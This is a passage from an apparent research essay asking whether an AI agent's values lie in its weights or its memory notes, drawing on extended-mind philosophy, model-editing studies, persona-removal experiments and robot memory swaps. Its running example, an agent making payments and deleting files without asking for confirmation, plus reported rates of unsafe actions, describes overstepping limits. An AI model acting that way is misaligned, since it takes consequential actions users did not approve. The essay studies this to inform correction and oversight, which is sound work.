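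Another of Gertler's cases is closer to how people use agents. Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook is part of both minds, the brothers share a single belief rather than holding two matching ones, which conflicts with the idea that each person has special access to their own mind. Agents that share a memory are in the same position. Special access is less of a concern for them, since a value here implies nothing about inner experience, but deleting one line could change several agents at once, including some whose users were happy with that line.

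### From beliefs to values

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto's notebook supplies a belief, but the wish to see the exhibition is his own. They only touch on whether wishes can be external too, suggesting that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold part of the customer's desires. The philosopher Skorburg goes further, arguing that virtue theorists should stop assuming that the thoughts and feelings that make up a virtue are all inside the person.

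Taken literally, the note that the user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation states a belief about the user rather than a value. It leads to unchecked payments because the model is already disposed to do what users want. On this reading, the value of serving the user was already in the weights, and the note added a mistaken belief about how to do it. Deleting the note corrects the belief and leaves the value unchanged. Herd's example of an agent that comes to count some animals as "people" has the same structure.

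But an agent that acts without asking across payments, appointments and file deletions also has a distinct disposition, which counts as a value here. In Sonnet 4.6, neither the weights nor the note had this value alone. The general value, doing what users want, is in the weights, while the specific one exists only when the weights and the note are together. Deleting the note can therefore work very well and still leave the agent likely to acquire a similar rule, because the general value will also lead it to act on its next mistaken belief about the user.

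In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that these are best understood as virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory, not as the model itself. If notes count as part of such a thread, the value belongs to the quasi-agent. Clearing all its notes might then end that quasi-agent and start another, rather than correct it. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Whether that applies to an AI agent depends on whether it has interests of its own, which a behavioural definition of value leaves open.

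### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and shares

Deleting an item tests only whether it was necessary in a given situation, meaning that the behaviour would not occur without it. It does not test whether the item was sufficient, meaning that it would produce the behaviour given everything else in the situation.

If deleting a note stops a behaviour, it doesn't follow that the value was located in the note. Removing the agent's payment tool or switching off the computer would also stop the agent from making payments without confirmation. The value isn't in the tool, though, because the agent would still skip confirmation in other kinds of work. The inference is more reasonable if deleting the note stops the behaviour across many kinds of task and leaves the agent's other abilities intact, but even then the result shows only that the note was needed.

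Someone might also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a failed correction that the value was somewhere else, when it was in both the weights and the notes. Suppose a developer has trained a model on logs of unchecked payments, so that it skips confirmation without any note, and the model also has a note that would make a careful model do the same. If the user deletes the note, the agent still skips confirmation because of its weights. If the developer retrains the model but leaves it willing to follow notes, the agent still skips confirmation because of the note. To stop the behaviour, they would have to change both the note and the weights.

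Real causes work some of the time. Let $w$ be the chance that the weights lead the agent to skip confirmation without help from the note, and $n$ the chance that the note does so without help from that tendency. If the two act independently, the combined rate is

$$r = 1-(1-w)(1-n)$$

With invented values of $w = 0.6$ and $n = 0.7$, the agent skips confirmation in 88 percent of tasks. Deleting the note lowers this to 60 percent, a reduction of about a third. Removing the tendency from the weights instead lowers it from 88 to 70 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. The two reductions add up to just over half of the behaviour, but making both changes removes all of it.

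When causes need each other to produce an effect, their shares of it add up to more than 100%. Liang and colleagues report the following figures for two models and their notes on coding tasks.

| Unsafe actions | Without notes | With the model's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 81.3% |

Deleting Sonnet 4.6's notes removes 99 percent of its unsafe actions, and replacing both the model and its notes with Fable 5 and Fable 5's notes removes 94 percent. These can't be shares of one total, because they add up to 193 percent. Compared with Fable 5 without notes, the rate of unsafe actions is 4.6 percentage points higher for Fable 5 with its notes, about 0.2 points higher for Sonnet 4.6 without notes, and about 81 points higher for Sonnet 4.6 with its notes. About 76 of those 81 points appear only when Sonnet 4.6 and its notes are combined, and the data give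 no basis for assigning them to one or the other.

A researcher could split the 76 points evenly, which would credit the notes with about 53 percent of the increase. But that figure depends on using Fable 5 as the comparison model. If the other model had followed notes as readily as Sonnet 4.6, the same method would have credited the notes with almost all of the increase. This dependence is the best argument for the view that the value has no particular location. Dividing the credit does make sense when a note raises the rate by the same number of points in every model, but the table shows that the effect can differ greatly between models.

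### What a successful edit shows about location

Researchers who study the inside of language models have met the same problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a small model by today's standards. They used causal tracing to find where each fact was stored. They added noise to the words for the subject, such as "Paris", until the model could no longer complete the sentence. They then restored the original internal activity at a few neighbouring layers of the model's 28 to see where this brought back the right answer. Separately, they edited the weights of single layers to make the model give a false answer.

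Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing had found the fact, contrary to what one would expect. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, because some layers were easy to edit for almost any fact. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues suggest that one layer can override what an earlier or later layer contributes, and summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They think that tracing shows where information is carried, whereas editing shows where one can usefully intervene.

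*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) later found that location does matter for whether an edit lasts. Edits to the parts of a model that turn stored knowledge into an answer could fail when the question or answer format changed, and further training could restore the old answers. Edits to the parts that look up the knowledge were more robust. This resembles the difference between deleting a note and changing what leads the agent to write it. Both can stop the behaviour at first, so we can learn more about its source from how long a correction lasts than from whether it initially works.

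Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, were more sceptical. An earlier study had made a model more truthful by altering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, small components that pass information between words. With that study's simple method, altering those heads worked much better than altering 16 random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in them. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as adjusting the whole model. Editing just one head was enough for 5 of the 24 heads picked at random. If an edit works equally well in many places, its success in one of them is hardly evidence that the behaviour was located there.

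It should be easier to tell whether a value is in the weights or the notes than to tell which layer it is in, because the boundary between weights and notes is much clearer. But an edit that fixes a problem still doesn't show what caused it. In tests by Mao and colleagues, an instruction to treat every note as unverified, called global downgrading, reduced failures even though its absence had not caused them.

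### Removing and restoring a persona

A better test is to remove something, check that the behaviour changes, and then put it back. Fraile Navarro (2026) did this in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* after a failure in an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The harness regularly sent Paul an automatic message, or heartbeat, to make it check for things to do. After a series of heartbeats, a user greeted Paul on the chat service Discord. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could talk to the user directly there.

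The agent lost the persona because the harness left out the text describing Paul whenever a session resumed. The harness added that text to the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the top of the context, only when a session started. The conversation history remained, so the agent could still read what it had said as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats displaced the persona, but this never happened in 46 tests with the persona text always present.

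In the main experiment, the agent received between 1 and 15 heartbeats and then a message from a person. Without the persona text in the system prompt, it failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as a third party or by sending the stock reply meant for heartbeats. With the text present throughout, it failed in none of 20 sessions. Restoring the text just before the person's message prevented the failure in all 10 sessions where this was tried. In 5 further sessions, the text was present at first, then removed, then restored within the same conversation, and the agent spoke as Paul again each time the text was restored.

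So the text was necessary in those sessions, and restoring it was sufficient. But the text wasn't necessary when a rich exchange with a person, rather than the heartbeats, came before it disappeared. In that version, the agent treated Paul as someone else in none of 20 sessions. The history could maintain the persona by itself, as a surviving copy of a note can preserve a value. Testing only one of the two versions would have wrongly suggested that either the system prompt or the history didn't matter.

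Even the 20 clean sessions may overstate how well the history worked. In another test without the persona text, the person's message no longer addressed the agent as Paul. None of the 10 agents showed an obvious problem, but when asked who they were, all 10 identified themselves as Claude. In a larger follow-up, 18 agents seemed to recover after a user corrected them, but only 1 of them spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona text.

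The agents thus returned to the identity that training had given the model, much as an agent without notes returns to its baseline. But the weights may not be the only source of that identity, since about 27,000 characters of the harness's own instructions stayed in the system prompt and may also have made the agent more likely to speak as the underlying assistant. The experiments covered one model and one kind of harness.

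An agent's identity and its values can change separately. An agent may call itself Claude and still ask before making payments, as Paul did, or call itself Paul and no longer follow anything in Paul's description. Fraile Navarro measured how the agents referred to themselves and whether they recognised that a person was talking to them. Testing for values would mean removing and restoring the text in the same way, but measuring what the agent chose in situations where Paul's priorities differ from the model's defaults.

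### Replacing and restoring a robot's memory

The Twin Otto case has a cleaner version in robots. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) studied two robot controllers with fixed weights and a memory of what the robot had seen and done. In one task, the robot picks up a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. Partway through, the researchers changed only the robot's stored history, replacing it with one from another run in which the block had come from a different tray.

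When each controller got its own history back as a control, one succeeded in all 48 runs and the other in 47. With the other history, neither succeeded in any of its 48 runs, and the robot always went for the tray recorded in the borrowed memory. The memory therefore determined which tray the robot chose. The controller's unchanged weights and instructions made the robot return the block to a tray at all. This matches the division between a belief stored in the notes and a more general value stored in the weights.

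In another task, the robot had to swap two blocks among three trays. The researchers cleared its memory and later restored either all of it or only a 4,096-byte record called the anchor. The robot succeeded in 26 of 36 runs with its memory undisturbed, 6 after clearing without restoration, and 20 with either kind of restoration. After the clearing, the memory had refilled with recent observations and a new anchor, but this anchor was based on what the robot saw after the clearing and was much less useful than the original. So the same weights and the same writing rule can fill an empty memory with different content if the circumstances have changed.

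These experiments also show how easy it is to mistake an irrelevant change in behavior for the relevant one. At one point in the swapping task, two histories called for different trays. Exchanging them altered the robot's movements in all 24 pairs of tests but never changed which tray it chose. Judged only by how much its movements changed, the robot would have seemed to use its memory successfully. Likewise, an agent whose notes are exchanged may write shorter or more cheerful messages and still send the payment without asking.

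### Exchanging the notes of two models

None of these tests swapped the weights as well as the memory. To distinguish the four positions, an experimenter would let two models work for the same users until both had written notes, then run each model with its own notes, with no notes, with its own notes restored, and with the other model's notes. The agents would have to be unable to write notes during the tests, so that they couldn't regenerate what had been deleted.

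Suppose model A skips confirmation when it has its own notes, and model B asks for confirmation with or without its own notes. Each row of the table is one possible result.

| A without notes | A with B's notes | B with A's notes | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks | asks | skips | A's notes are enough to change either model |
| skips | skips | asks | A's weights are enough, and its notes don't affect B |
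| asks | asks | asks | The behaviour needs A's weights and A's notes together |
| skips | skips | skips | A's weights and A's notes are each enough |
| skips | asks | asks | A's weights produce the behaviour, and B's notes hold it back |
| asks | skips | asks | A reacts to having notes at all, or reads something into B's notes that B doesn't |

Deletion alone gives only the first column, so it can't distinguish the three rows where A asks for confirmation once its notes are gone. The difference matters to the user. If A's notes are enough to produce the behaviour in either model, changing models won't help while the notes remain, but it would work as well as deletion if the behaviour needs both the notes and A's model. If A doesn't start skipping confirmation again when its notes are restored, something else changed along with the deletion, such as a work file or the model version, and the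 other results are hard to interpret.

The results would be rates, which rarely match one row exactly. By the usual statistical standards, about 10 runs per combination are enough to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 70 percent, but distinguishing 30 percent from 40 percent takes about 360. The experimenter would also need many sets of notes from each model, since a single unusual note could otherwise decide the result. Filler text would be needed as a control.

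If the models can also write notes, the same design can test what happens over time. Each model starts with the other's notes and works for the same kinds of user as before. If A gradually rewrites the rule about skipping confirmation while B drops it, the weights determine which notes last, as with the backflow of facts. If A stays careful and B stays reckless, the notes are sustaining the behavior that preserves them, and a deletion or replacement should last too. This result could differ from that of the first part of the experiment. An agent might need its note to skip confirmation tomorrow, which makes the value look like it is located in the note, but its weights might still lead it to write the same rule again within a few months, whatever note it was given.
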